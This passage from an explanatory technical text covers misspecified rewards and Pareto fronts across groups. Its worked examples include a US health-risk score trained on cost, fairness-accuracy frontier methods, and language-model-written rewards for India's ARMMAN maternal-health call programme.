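At each input x, f\* has the lowest possible expected loss, so its expected loss is no higher than that of h. Averaging over the inputs in any group g preserves this inequality, which proves the first direction. For the converse, suppose f is not Bayes-optimal. Then for some inputs that actually occur, another prediction has a lower expected loss. Those inputs form a group, and a predictor that uses the better predictions on them and matches f elsewhere has a lower expected loss for that group.

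In the text-message example, the best rule based on age sends messages in the morning to people under 30 or over 60 and in the evening to everyone else. This rule is best for each of A, B and C, and for any mixture of them that the programme can pick out by age. If the model isn't given age, A is no longer a set of inputs and the observation doesn't apply to it.

The best possible predictor for a group can still be inaccurate for it. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of face recognition when something covers part of the face. Noise may keep errors high on those images whatever model is used.

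In pure prediction with no shared budget, therefore, a trade-off between groups that can be defined from the inputs must come from a model class too restricted to match f\*, data too few or too unrepresentative for the designer to find f\*, or an objective that rewards something other than low loss, such as equal errors. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that trade-offs return when designers minimise the worst-off group's error within a fixed class of models, and that they become more severe as designers add groups. Their method repairs a model one group at a time and avoids these trade-offs by letting the model grow.

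The observation is about predictions, but the same proof extends to any policy in which the action taken for one person affects nobody else. Calls don't meet that condition, because calling is the best action for each of the 180 people considered alone, but the staff can make only 90 calls. Traffic doesn't meet it either, because holding one car back changes how fast the others can move.

### Waste and the wrong point on the front

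Within whatever limits apply, a misspecified reward can either waste resources, so that another feasible policy would be better for at least one group and worse for none, or lead to the wrong point on the Pareto front.

Suppose 20 of the 60 people the programme calls in group A would have benefited just as much without a call, so their calls are wasted. Moving those 20 calls to C adds 6 units to C's benefit without reducing anyone else's, so the original policy is dominated. It is still the best policy under a reward that counts 0.5 units for every call to A, because a call to C scores only 0.3.

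Raising C's weight to 1.5 is a poor remedy, because C then takes all 30 of B's calls while the 20 wasted calls stay in A. To gain the 6 units without making any group worse off, the designer has to change the reward so that it credits the difference a call makes, not just how well people do afterward.

To avoid this waste, the programme also has to identify the 20 people who don't need a call. If it can't, a call to a random member of A adds a third of a unit on average, so A would lose about 6.7 units if 20 calls moved to C. That is more than C would gain.

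In the original version of the programme, where every call to A does add 0.5 units, the policy wastes no calls. But if the designer wanted every group to get something, the reward leads to the wrong point on the Pareto front, and correcting it requires taking calls from A or B.

Pan and colleagues distinguish misweighting, which gives the right goals the wrong relative importance, from a wrong ontology, which measures the wrong thing in place of a goal. When the goals are outcomes for different groups, misweighting typically leads to the wrong point on the front, while a wrong ontology can also cause waste. Misweighting cannot cause waste if the reward is a weighted sum of the true group outcomes and every weight is above zero. A Pareto improvement would raise at least one term and lower none, so it would raise the sum. The policy with the highest sum therefore leaves no Pareto improvement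 to make.

### A health score trained on cost

A health-risk score used in the United States had the wrong ontology, and correcting it meant giving some patients' places in a care programme to others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the score at a large academic hospital, which used it to choose patients for the programme's dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The score comes from a prediction algorithm, not reinforcement learning, but the quantity it learns to predict plays the same role as a reward.

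The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with later costs and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims but not race. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

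The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including barriers to care for poorer patients, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. Someone who checked the score only against costs would have found little wrong with it.

To estimate how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The number of places did not change, so about 29 in every 100 went from White patients to Black patients. The patients who gained places were sicker than those they replaced, which is a strong argument for the correction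 given the programme's purpose. But because other patients lost their places, the correction was not a Pareto improvement in terms of places.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new predictors on different targets and examined the patients that each one ranked in the top 3%.

| What the predictor learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
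|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors used the same training method and none used race, so the differences come from the target. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In the manufacturer's national data on about 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

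Whether the original algorithm was dominated depends on how we measure a group's outcome. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared it with alternatives that also enrolled 3% of patients. They measured each group's outcome by the average number of active chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had the following year, so a higher number means that the places went to sicker people. They split the data at random seven times, and each time an algorithm trained on health did better for both groups. In the first split, the average rose from 6.33 to 7.44 for Black patients and from 5.14 to 7.35 for White patients.

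By that measure, the hospital's algorithm was dominated. But the measure is the average need of the people enrolled, which can rise for a group that loses places because the patients who lose them drop out of the average. If the outcome is the number of places each group gets, any gain for one group is still a loss for the other.

The result also depends on how accuracy is defined. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by expected health costs instead of health needs, their test did not establish that the algorithm was dominated. That doesn't prove the algorithm was on the front. They note that such a test can fail because the data contain too little evidence or because the method for proposing alternatives is too weak to find a better one.

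Proving that the algorithm was on the Pareto front would not have justified its target. None of the three predictors in the table dominates another on the shares of costs and chronic conditions captured. The predictor trained on total cost captures the most cost, and the one trained on chronic conditions captures the most chronic conditions. Reducing costs was part of the programme's purpose, so the manufacturer had a reason to choose cost. But a hospital that mainly wanted to reach the sickest patients would have had the wrong reward, however well the algorithm identified expensive patients.

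## Mapping the Pareto front

When a patch for group C takes away group B's calls, the designer needs to know what else the programme could have done. One way to find out is to map the Pareto front. The designer produces many policies, measures what every group gets from each, and sees where the current policy lies.

1. Choose the group outcomes. Each group gets one number, measured separately from any reward, such as units of benefit per week.
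2. Write down what stays fixed, such as the 90 calls, the shared model and the information staff have about members. The reward does not belong on this list.
3. Produce many policies, by training the system under many different objectives or, in a small problem, by working through the possibilities.
4. Measure every policy, including the current one, on the outcomes from step 1.
5. Remove each policy that another one dominates. The policies left over are the estimated front.
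6. Locate the current policy. If another policy dominates it, record how much each group could gain at no cost to the others. If none does, record what one group's gain would cost the rest.

All the measurements in step 4 have to start from the same situation. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one of two groups starts with a small advantage. If the aim is to maximise the worse-off group's total, the best policy favours the group that started behind. The same policy would be wrong if both groups had started equal.

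For step 5, the designer can make a table with a row and a column for every policy and enter a 1 wherever the row's policy dominates the column's. The policies whose columns contain no 1s form the estimated front. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* to compare generated images scored by several reward models.

For the two-group policy that left 20 calls unmade, step 6 would record that C could have had 6 more units, or A 10 more, without any group getting less.

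### Objectives for generating policies

Step 3 needs a supply of different objectives. If V₁ to V_g are the outcomes of g groups, the simplest is a weighted sum,

maximise w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_gV_g,

which the designer repeats with many sets of weights. Every weight should be above zero. If C's weight is zero in the two-group programme, a policy that calls everyone in A and leaves the other 30 calls unmade scores as well as one that uses them on C.

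Another method is to guarantee one group a minimum and do the best for another:

maximise V_C subject to V_A ≥ c.

Raising c from 0 to 30 traces the front between A and C. With more groups, each group except the one being maximised needs its own minimum.

The designer can also sweep over generalised means, which Cousins and colleagues call power means:

W_p = ((V₁^p + V₂^p + … + V_g^p) / g)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

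At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, so it ranks policies by their total. As p falls, gains to groups with low outcomes count for more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the sum of the logarithms of the groups' outcomes, and at minus infinity it is the outcome of the worst-off group. The best policies in the call programme with all three groups are as follows, with calls averaged over several weeks.

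| p | Calls (A, B, C) | Benefit (A, B, C) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 30, 0 | 30, 12, 0 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 37.5, 30, 22.5 | 18.8, 12, 6.8 | 37.5 |
| 0 | 30, 30, 30 | 15, 12, 9 | 36 |
| −1 | 26.4, 29.5, 34.1 | 13.2, 11.8, 10.2 | 35.2 |
| −∞ | 23.0, 28.7, 38.3 | 11.5, 11.5, 11.5 | 34.5 |

The sweep runs from the largest total to equal outcomes, but B's benefit barely changes between them, so the sweep finds only a narrow path across the front. The policy that gives nothing to A, 24 units to B and 9 to C is also on the front, but no value of p selects it. A designer who wants the whole front has to combine methods, or vary the reward's formula as well as its numbers, as Verma and colleagues do with rewards written by a language model.

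Generalised means are also harder to train on. Cousins and colleagues show this with a system that has two actions, one worth 1 unit to the first group and the other worth 1 unit to the second. The objective is the worse-off group's total. They train with policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly picks the best next action on the assumption that the old policy will apply afterwards. If the old policy always serves the first group, the update assumes that group will keep being served, so it switches entirely to the second group. The next update switches back. If a reward one step ahead counts for at least half as much as a reward now, the policy alternates forever and never reaches the best policy, which chooses each action half the time. A designer who stopped training at an arbitrary round would record an extreme policy as the best available compromise.

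### Points that weighted sums miss

Suppose only three policies exist for two groups, with outcomes of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If the first group has a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w must be at least a half, so one of the first two policies always scores at least 5, and no weights select (4, 4).

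The other objectives do select (4, 4). It is the best policy for the second group if the first group must get at least 4. Generalised means also select it for any p below about 0.76. At p = 0.5, for instance, (4, 4) scores 4 and each of the extremes scores 2.5.

If the system may choose between policies at random, (4, 4) is no longer on the Pareto front, because tossing a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each group 5 on average. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves a general result for a machine that acts on behalf of two players. If the machine can pick its policy using a random number drawn at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities. Mixing two policies makes every point on the straight line between them achievable, which fills in any dent in the front where weighted sums would miss a point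 such as (4, 4).

Even then, weights cannot single out (5, 5), just as they could not single out the equal division of the 90 calls. Critch acknowledges that where the front is flat, the weights determine only the flat stretch, not a point on it, and suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the front curves.

Whether (5, 5) is better than (4, 4) depends on what the designer counted as an outcome in step 1. In Critch's model, the machine draws once and keeps to the result, so one player ends up with 10 and the other with nothing. A health programme that tosses the coin every week will give both groups an average of about 5 a week over a year. A city that tosses it once to decide where to build a clinic will leave one group without a clinic, and might reasonably prefer a guaranteed (4, 4).

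Some compromise actions are better than any mixture of the actions that each group prefers. Cousins and colleagues add a third action to their example that gives each group two-thirds of a unit, whereas mixing the first two equally gives each group only half a unit. Maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards selects the third action whenever the first group's weight is between one-third and two-thirds. But a system that explores by serving each group's interests in turn is unlikely to try the third action often enough in either group's turn to learn what it does. A search that trains one policy for each group and mixes the results can therefore miss a policy that is better for both.

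### When the parties disagree about the facts

Critch's main result concerns players with different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure the robot's camera will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure it will show green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs.

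A robot that applies fixed weights after looking at the cake can't give both Alice and Bob an expected payoff of 27. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, it splits the cake and each gets 20. At any other weight, at least one of them expects less than 27. To reach 27 for both, the robot must multiply each player's weight by the probability that player gave to what the camera showed. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, compared with 10 for splitting it.

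Both players can expect 27 only because at least one of them is wrong. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each player will get 15 on average, while splitting the cake would have given each of them 20. A designer who measures every group's outcome from the same records is using one set of beliefs, so Critch's result reduces to fixed weights. The shifting weights matter when representatives of the groups negotiate over a policy before anyone knows how it will turn out.

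### What a search can prove

Suppose a designer tests 200 policies and finds one that is better for group C than the current policy and no worse for A or B. The current policy is dominated, and no later discovery can change that. If none of the 200 dominates the current policy, the designer has learned much less, because an untested policy still might. The outcomes of tested policies are known to be achievable, so the front found by a search is a lower bound on the true front, which may lie well beyond it. To show that a trade-off is genuine, the designer needs an upper bound, meaning a proof that no policy within the stated limits, tested or not, could do better.

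In the call programme such a proof is short. Under the weights that make every call score 1, no possible policy can score more than 90:

2V_A + 2.5V_B + (10/3)V_C ≤ 90.

A policy that reaches 90 must be on the front, since a Pareto improvement would push the sum above 90. This argument depends only on the budget and the benefit of each call, so it also applies to untested policies. Training a large neural network on the same weighted sum would not give this guarantee, because training may not find the highest possible score.

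Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, use the same idea for algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. For any pair of weights on the groups' errors, they can calculate the lowest weighted error any algorithm could have. This is possible because one person's decision doesn't affect another's, so the best algorithm picks, for each kind of person, whichever decision has the lower expected weighted error. Each pair of weights gives a line that no algorithm can cross, and together the lines outline the achievable set exactly, because that set is convex. Liu and Molinari estimate the lines from a sample and test whether a given algorithm lies on the front. They adopt the definition of the front by Liang and colleagues, which also counts the gap between the groups' errors.

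The method of Auerbach and colleagues, who found that the hospital's health-risk algorithm could be improved, does not need an upper bound. The analyst uses one part of the data to look for a better algorithm and the rest to check that its advantage is more than chance. The analyst can impose almost any constraint on the algorithms considered, including a cap on how many people a programme admits. Because an analyst could keep splitting the data until one split happened to give a favourable result, Auerbach and colleagues repeat the procedure over several splits and use the median result. The analyst can also test whether an improvement of a stated size exists for each group.

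They designed it for disputes under US discrimination law. A policy that disproportionately harms a protected group may still be lawful if it serves a legitimate need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need too. Finding one such alternative is enough to defeat the policy, but a challenger who searches badly can lose even though a better algorithm exists.

A training run can also suggest a trade-off without proving one. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on a single score for how well a picture matches its description. After 200 steps that score had risen by 3.4%, and two scores for human preference had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps the first score was up 7.3% and the other two were down 2.8% and 4.4%. Ba and colleagues read this as a conflict between the scores. But the training ignored the preference scores, so they could have fallen even if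 it was possible to raise the first score without lowering them. Ba and colleagues' own method, which trains on several scores together, produced some pictures that beat a baseline on all four scores.

### An upper bound for classifiers

The accuracy limit that Wang and colleagues measured in their missing-data experiment is the kind of upper bound needed here. Their fairness front gives the highest accuracy any classifier could reach at each permitted level of unfairness, given unlimited data and computing power. They use the front to measure aleatoric discrimination, which is the part of the problem due to the data themselves. Epistemic discrimination is the distance between a particular classifier and the front, and a better method could remove it.

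Nobody can check every possible classifier, so Wang and colleagues work with a small table that gives the probability of each prediction for each group and true answer. With two groups and yes-or-no answers, the table has eight entries. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these entries, and the usual fairness limits are also simple to write in terms of them, so a computer can easily find the most accurate table that meets them. But no classifier could produce some of these tables. For example, a table with no mistakes would be possible only if people's records always revealed the true answer.

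Wang and colleagues exclude the impossible tables using a 1950s result by the statistician David Blackwell. He called one source of information more informative than another if anyone using the first can achieve every result possible with the second. He proved that this holds exactly when the second can be made from the first by adding randomness. A classifier makes its prediction from a person's record, perhaps with some randomness, so the record must be more informative about the person's group and true answer than the prediction is.

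This requirement becomes a set of inequalities if we imagine someone choosing from a short menu of bets on a person's group and true answer. A bettor who sees the full record can expect to win at least as much as one who sees only the prediction. Every menu therefore sets a limit on the table:

best expected winnings from the prediction ≤ best expected winnings from the record.

Because there are infinitely many menus, the algorithm adds their limits one at a time. It starts with none, finds the most accurate table, adds the menu limit that this table breaks most badly, and solves again. At every stage it still allows some impossible tables but excludes no possible ones, so its answer is never below the true front, provided its estimates from the data are accurate enough. Existing fairness methods give lower bounds because each one trains an actual classifier. Where the upper and lower bounds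 nearly meet, they locate the front.

Wang and colleagues used menus of six bets and 20 rounds on four datasets:

- Adult, which records whether people earn more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups.
- COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended, with African-American and Caucasian defendants as the groups.
- German Credit, which records whether a loan was a good decision, with borrowers under and over 25 as the groups.
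- HSLS, which records school pupils' mathematics scores in five bands, with four racial groups.

Wang and colleagues measured unfairness as the largest difference between groups in the chance of receiving a given prediction, among people with the same true answer. Without the limits from Blackwell's result, their upper bound on accuracy was close to 100% at every level of unfairness, too high to be useful. With those limits, two leading fairness methods came close to the bound when they started from a nearly optimal classifier. The researchers graph the remaining gaps and describe them as small, but don't give numbers. They conclude that new methods could gain little on these standard datasets.

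In the missing-data experiment, Wang and colleagues filled each gap in the records with the most common value. The accuracy of the leading method they tested fell along with the bound. No training method could have recovered the accuracy lost from the bound using the same filled-in records. A different way of handling the gaps might have recovered some of it, because theirs discarded the information about which entries were missing.

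The same table could be used to compare one group's outcome with another's, although Wang and colleagues do not do this. Each group's accuracy is also a weighted sum of the entries, so a designer could maximise C's accuracy while keeping A's above a chosen minimum, under the same limits from Blackwell's result. The designer could also add a cap on the total number of favourable decisions, since that total is a weighted sum of the entries too.

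In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the system's later observations, so the method does not carry over directly. A designer can sometimes get an upper bound by relaxing a limit. If staff could make their 4,680 calls at any time in the year instead of 90 each week, they could still follow every policy that the weekly limit allows. If the designer can solve this easier problem exactly, they can use its best result as an upper bound on the best result under the weekly limit.

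### Sampling error and unseen outcomes

Every point on the map is an estimate from a limited number of people, so it can be misleading. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) test the same trained model on two samples from the COMPAS data and get two different curves of accuracy against unfairness. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve looks clearly worse than the other.

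They therefore put intervals around the estimated curve. One tool for this, Hoeffding's inequality, also works for a single group's outcome. If the outcome is a share, such as the share of appointments kept, and the designer measures it on n people chosen at random, the true share lies within

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the measured one with a probability of at least 1 − α. At 95% confidence the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 people and 17.5 points with 60. A small group's outcome could therefore appear to fall by 10 points after a patch that did it no harm.

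Searching many policies adds another error. If the designer tests 100 policies on the same people, some will look good for a group by luck, and those are the most likely to remain after step 5. The estimated front can then lie beyond the true one, which undermines its use as a lower bound. The designer can measure the remaining policies again on new people, or widen the margins. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin must grow from 4.3 to 6.9 points to cover 100 policies and three groups at once.

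*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses the loss from estimating an algorithm from limited data, across the whole front at once. The difference between the errors the designer aims for and those the groups get shrinks with the inverse square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people. Even with the best estimator by the paper's standard, one group can lose much more than the other, so a designer who chooses a point on the front that looks fair may get an unfair result.

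Some outcomes are missing from the data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The call programme collects no evidence about what a call does for C while it makes no calls to C. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study fronts when outcomes are missing in this way. They measure accuracy by the rate of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the groups' rates of favourable decisions are. Sometimes the observed data are enough to show that the current algorithm is not on the front. Liu and colleagues can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

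Otherwise, they need stronger assumptions to locate the front. One is that among people with the same recorded attributes, those whose outcomes are missing resemble those whose outcomes are known. Another is that every kind of person has some chance of being selected. The second assumption fails for a group the policy never serves, so the possible gains of a neglected group are the hardest to estimate. The call programme could solve this by making five calls a week to randomly chosen members of C. If it took those calls from B, B would lose 2 units a week and C would gain 1.5, and the designer would begin to learn how much C could benefit.

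### More groups and fewer training runs

With many groups, dominated policies become harder to find. If an alternative has an independent 50% chance of being better for each group, it is better for both of two groups 25% of the time, but for all of ten groups only about 0.1% of the time. Most policies then survive step 5, including many poor ones. Ba and colleagues report a similar decline for their image generator. With their method, 48% of pictures beat the baseline on two scores, but only 17% on all four. They also count the pictures that are worse on every score, because average scores can rise despite them.

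The number of training runs also grows quickly with the number of groups. If the weights add up to 1 and move in steps of a tenth, there are 11 combinations for two groups, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Taufiq and colleagues avoid retraining by giving a single model an extra input that sets how heavily the training objective penalises unfairness. This input varies at random during training, so the model learns the whole range, and the designer can then trace the curve by changing the input. This cuts the computation at least tenfold.

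A policy could take the groups' weights as an input in the same way, though Taufiq and colleagues work only with classifiers. The guarantee that one model performs as well as many separate ones assumes the model is large enough. If it is too small, its curve will fall short of the front and may make a trade-off look worse than it is.

Decision-makers may not need the whole front. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small portfolio of reinforcement learning policies that includes, for every generalised mean with p up to 1, a policy that scores close to the best possible. They give algorithms with guarantees on the trade-off between the portfolio's size, its closeness to the best score and the computing time.

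In the call programme, a portfolio of two policies comes within about 7% of the best score for every such p. One policy has the largest total but makes no calls to C, and it is the better choice for p above about 0.7. The other gives each group about 11.5 units and is better for lower values. Making 30 calls to each group, a reasonable single choice, falls as much as 22% short. Kim and colleagues offer such portfolios to decision-makers who cannot agree on a value of p. But all these means treat the groups alike, so a programme with a special duty to C would also need policies that give C more than the others.

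## An experiment with rewards written by a language model

A real programme in India is structured much like the invented one with 90 calls. ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation, sends weekly automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, so health workers phone some of them to win back their attention, but there are far more women than the workers can reach. Verma and colleagues used this programme's data to study rewards written by a language model, and measured what happened to groups not named in the model's instructions. They worked entirely in simulation.

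### Ranking people for a call

In a bandit problem, a planner repeatedly picks from a set of options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In the model of the ARMMAN programme, each woman is an arm. She is in the good state in weeks when she listens to the messages and in the bad state when she doesn't. The bandit is "restless" because her state can change whether or not anybody calls her.

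Calculating the best plan exactly is impractical because the calculation would have to cover every combination of the women's states. Planners commonly use a shortcut that Peter Whittle published in 1988. They calculate a number for each woman, called the Whittle index, and call the women with the highest indices. A woman's index is the extra reward for not calling her this week that would make calling and not calling her equally good.

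Suppose a woman has stopped listening. She has a 20% chance of listening next week without a call and a 40% chance with one. Once she is listening, she has a 70% chance of listening again the following week, whether or not anyone calls. A week of listening is worth 1, and each week of delay takes 10% off the value of a benefit. Counting next week alone, the call is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. But a woman who listens next week is also more likely to listen later. If D is the advantage of being in the good state rather than the bad one, then

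D = 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.2) × D,

which makes D about 1.82. The call is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.82, or about 0.33, and this is her index. A woman who is already listening has an index of zero, because a call would not change her chances.

The designer controls the ranking through the reward. Under ARMMAN's standard objective, a week of listening counts as 1 for everyone. If the designer counts it as 2 for women on low incomes, their indices double, and the index of the woman in the example rises from 0.33 to 0.65. In the invented programme, a small change in a weight could move 30 calls at once because everyone in a group gained equally from a call. In this model the women's indices differ, so raising a group's weight moves its members up the ranking a few at a time.

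### From an instruction to a reward

Health workers may want to favour certain women without knowing which numbers would do it. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, let them give the instruction in ordinary language. The Decision-Language Model works in a loop:

1. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the instruction and a list of what the programme knows about each woman, such as her age, income and education.
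2. It writes several candidate rewards, each a line of computer code.
3. A planner works out a policy for each candidate and simulates it.
4. The language model sees how much of the resulting benefit went to each age, income and education bracket, and picks the candidate that best fits the instruction.
5. The chosen candidate goes into the next request as an example, and the loop repeats.

Small differences in the code can matter a great deal. If an instruction names older women and women on low incomes, one candidate reward might count a week of listening only for women who are both. Another might count the week once for each description that fits, so a woman who is older but not on a low income scores 1 and a woman who is both scores 2. Verma and colleagues give two rewards with this structure as possible readings of one instruction.

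Behari and colleagues tested the loop on 16 instructions, using data on 7,668 mothers. They scored each policy with a human-written reward for the same instruction, scaled so that calling women at random scored 0 and a policy trained directly on the human reward scored 1. The loop averaged 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the model's first attempts and 0.57 for ARMMAN's standard objective.

This test could show little about the effects on other groups. When the instruction is to favour the oldest women, the human reward counts a week of listening as 2.1 for them and 0.1 for everyone else, so a policy could greatly reduce listening among younger women and still score close to 1.

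### Poor choices and unexpected losses

Verma and colleagues gave the loop instructions that each named two groups. They then plotted every candidate reward by its benefit to each group and marked the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate dominated. Sometimes the language model chose a reward on this front that strongly favoured one group. In many other cases it chose a dominated reward, which could harm one group while greatly helping the other.

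On average, the worse-off of the two named groups got 5.3% less benefit than under the standard objective, even though the instruction was to prioritize it. Scarcity alone cannot explain this, because other ways of choosing among candidates left both named groups better off on average.

An example in the paper's appendix suggests how a reward can waste calls. The instruction was to focus on highly educated women. One candidate reward subtracted a fixed number for each education level and ignored whether a woman was listening. A call cannot change that score, so every woman's Whittle index is zero and the ranking is arbitrary. A second candidate counted weeks of listening by graduates. In simulation, it produced 39% more benefit for graduates than the first and 11% more in total. Every education level and age band did better under it, and only the highest income bracket did slightly worse.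 The language model chose the better candidate in this case, but it relied on a table of 19 group totals for each one.

Some groups that the instructions didn't mention also lost out. When the instruction was to prioritise women on low incomes, the chosen reward raised their benefit but lowered that of highly educated women. Income and education are correlated, so a reward that moves calls towards one income bracket also changes how many go to each education level. A health worker who checked only the results for low-income women would have missed this loss and concluded that the patch had worked.

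### Scoring every candidate for every objective

In Verma and colleagues' remedy, the Social Choice Language Model, the language model still writes the candidates but no longer makes the final choice. A separate selector scores each candidate on every objective in the instruction, combines the scores with a welfare function, and picks the candidate with the highest result. The user chooses the welfare function, which can be the sum of the scores, their product or the lowest of them. These are three of the generalised means used to trace a front.

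The selector scores how well a candidate serves a named group by simulating the candidate's policy and evaluating the outcome with a reward written for that group alone. It expresses the result as a change from the standard policy. A version that needs less computation has the language model rate each candidate from 1 to 5 instead.

The user can also add objectives that the instruction leaves out, such as keeping the total benefit high or keeping its distribution across, say, education levels close to what it was under the standard policy. The selector measures the change in distribution with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much benefit moves and how many brackets it crosses.

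Scores from simulation are noisy, but small errors cause only a limited loss of welfare. If every score is positive and within a factor α of the truth, the chosen candidate's welfare falls short of the best candidate's by at most a fraction 1 − α². When α is 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. This guarantee is only relative to the other candidates, which could all be poor.

### What the simulations found

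Verma and colleagues simulated 15 populations based on ARMMAN's data and ran each simulation with ten random seeds. Each simulation had 2,100 women, 210 calls a week and 12 weekly steps. The experiment used 18 instructions, six naming one group and twelve naming two. For each instruction, the language model wrote 20 candidate rewards, four in each of five rounds.

On instructions that named two groups, the language model's own choices produced a combined gain of 6.2% in the groups' benefits (the sum of the two percentage changes), but the worse-off group lost 5.3%. The selector that maximised the sum of its scores produced a combined gain of 21.5%, and the worse-off group gained 2.2%. Maximising the lowest score produced a combined gain of 11.5%, and the worse-off group gained about the same as before, 2.1%. Maximising the lowest score may not have helped the worse-off group more because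 the selector's scores and the final measurements define the groups differently.

Accurate scoring mattered, as did separating the task of writing rewards from the task of choosing among them. When the selector used the language model's ratings and maximised their sum, the combined gain fell to 8.7% and the worse-off group lost 6.5%.

Verma and colleagues then added a request not to shift benefits across any feature the instruction did not mention. They gave it to the language model in words and to the selector as extra objectives. The results below cover all 18 instructions, with standard errors after the ± sign. For instructions that name two groups, the gain is again the sum of the changes for both groups.

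| Who chose the reward | Asked to limit side effects? | Gain for named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8% ± 0.9 | 0.302 ± 0.02 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% ± 0.7 | 0.276 ± 0.02 |
| Separate selector | No | 13.1% ± 0.9 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |
| Separate selector | Yes | 15.4% ± 0.9 | 0.099 ± 0.01 |

With the selector, the request to protect the other groups cut the unintended shift by about two-thirds and did not visibly reduce the named groups' gain. With the language model alone, the same request wiped out that gain and reduced the unintended shift barely measurably. A designer who had tried only the language model could easily have concluded that protecting the other groups required a large sacrifice from the named ones.

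The number of calls was the same throughout, so the budget did not force most of the shift. Better candidates were probably available all along. Verma and colleagues report generating 360 candidates for each population, 20 for each of the 18 instructions. This suggests that the requests to limit side effects changed only which existing reward was chosen.

The rise from 13.1% to 15.4% is weaker evidence. If the two averages were independent, the 2.2-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could explain it. The figures make a large loss for the named groups unlikely, but they don't show that limiting side effects helped them. The pattern was similar on fully invented populations, where the selector's gain went from 9.3% to 10.0% while the shift fell from 1.218 to 0.239.

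Asking the selector to protect the total benefit reduced the fall in that total, relative to the standard policy, from 5.4% to 3.9%, but it also reduced the named groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%. A third version asked the selector to protect the total and limit side effects together. The total again fell by about 3.9%, but the named groups gained 11.5%. Part of the drop from 13.1% to 8.9% therefore came from how the selector combined its scores, rather than from a genuine trade-off.

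### Who pays for a smaller shift

A smaller shift does not necessarily mean a smaller loss. In a hypothetical example, a programme makes 100 calls, 25 to each of four kinds of women, and every call does the same amount of good. The designer wants women on low incomes to get 70 calls instead of 50, and two rewards achieve this.

| Women | Standard policy | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
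| Low income, less educated | 25 | 45 | 35 |
| Low income, more educated | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| High income, less educated | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| High income, more educated | 25 | 5 | 15 |

The first reward takes all 20 calls from the more educated women with high incomes, so the more educated go from 50 calls to 30. The second takes ten calls from high-income women at each education level and leaves both levels at 50. This avoids the unintended shift by education, but the less educated women with high incomes lose ten calls they would have kept under the first reward. Neither reward dominates the other when we count all four kinds of women separately. Under both rewards, the 20 extra calls for women with low incomes have to come from women with high incomes.

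The fall from 0.316 to 0.099 could have happened in the same way. It shows that the side effects on unnamed features were mostly avoidable, but not that no group lost anything. The distance also counts both gains and losses for a group as shifts, so a Pareto improvement could raise it.

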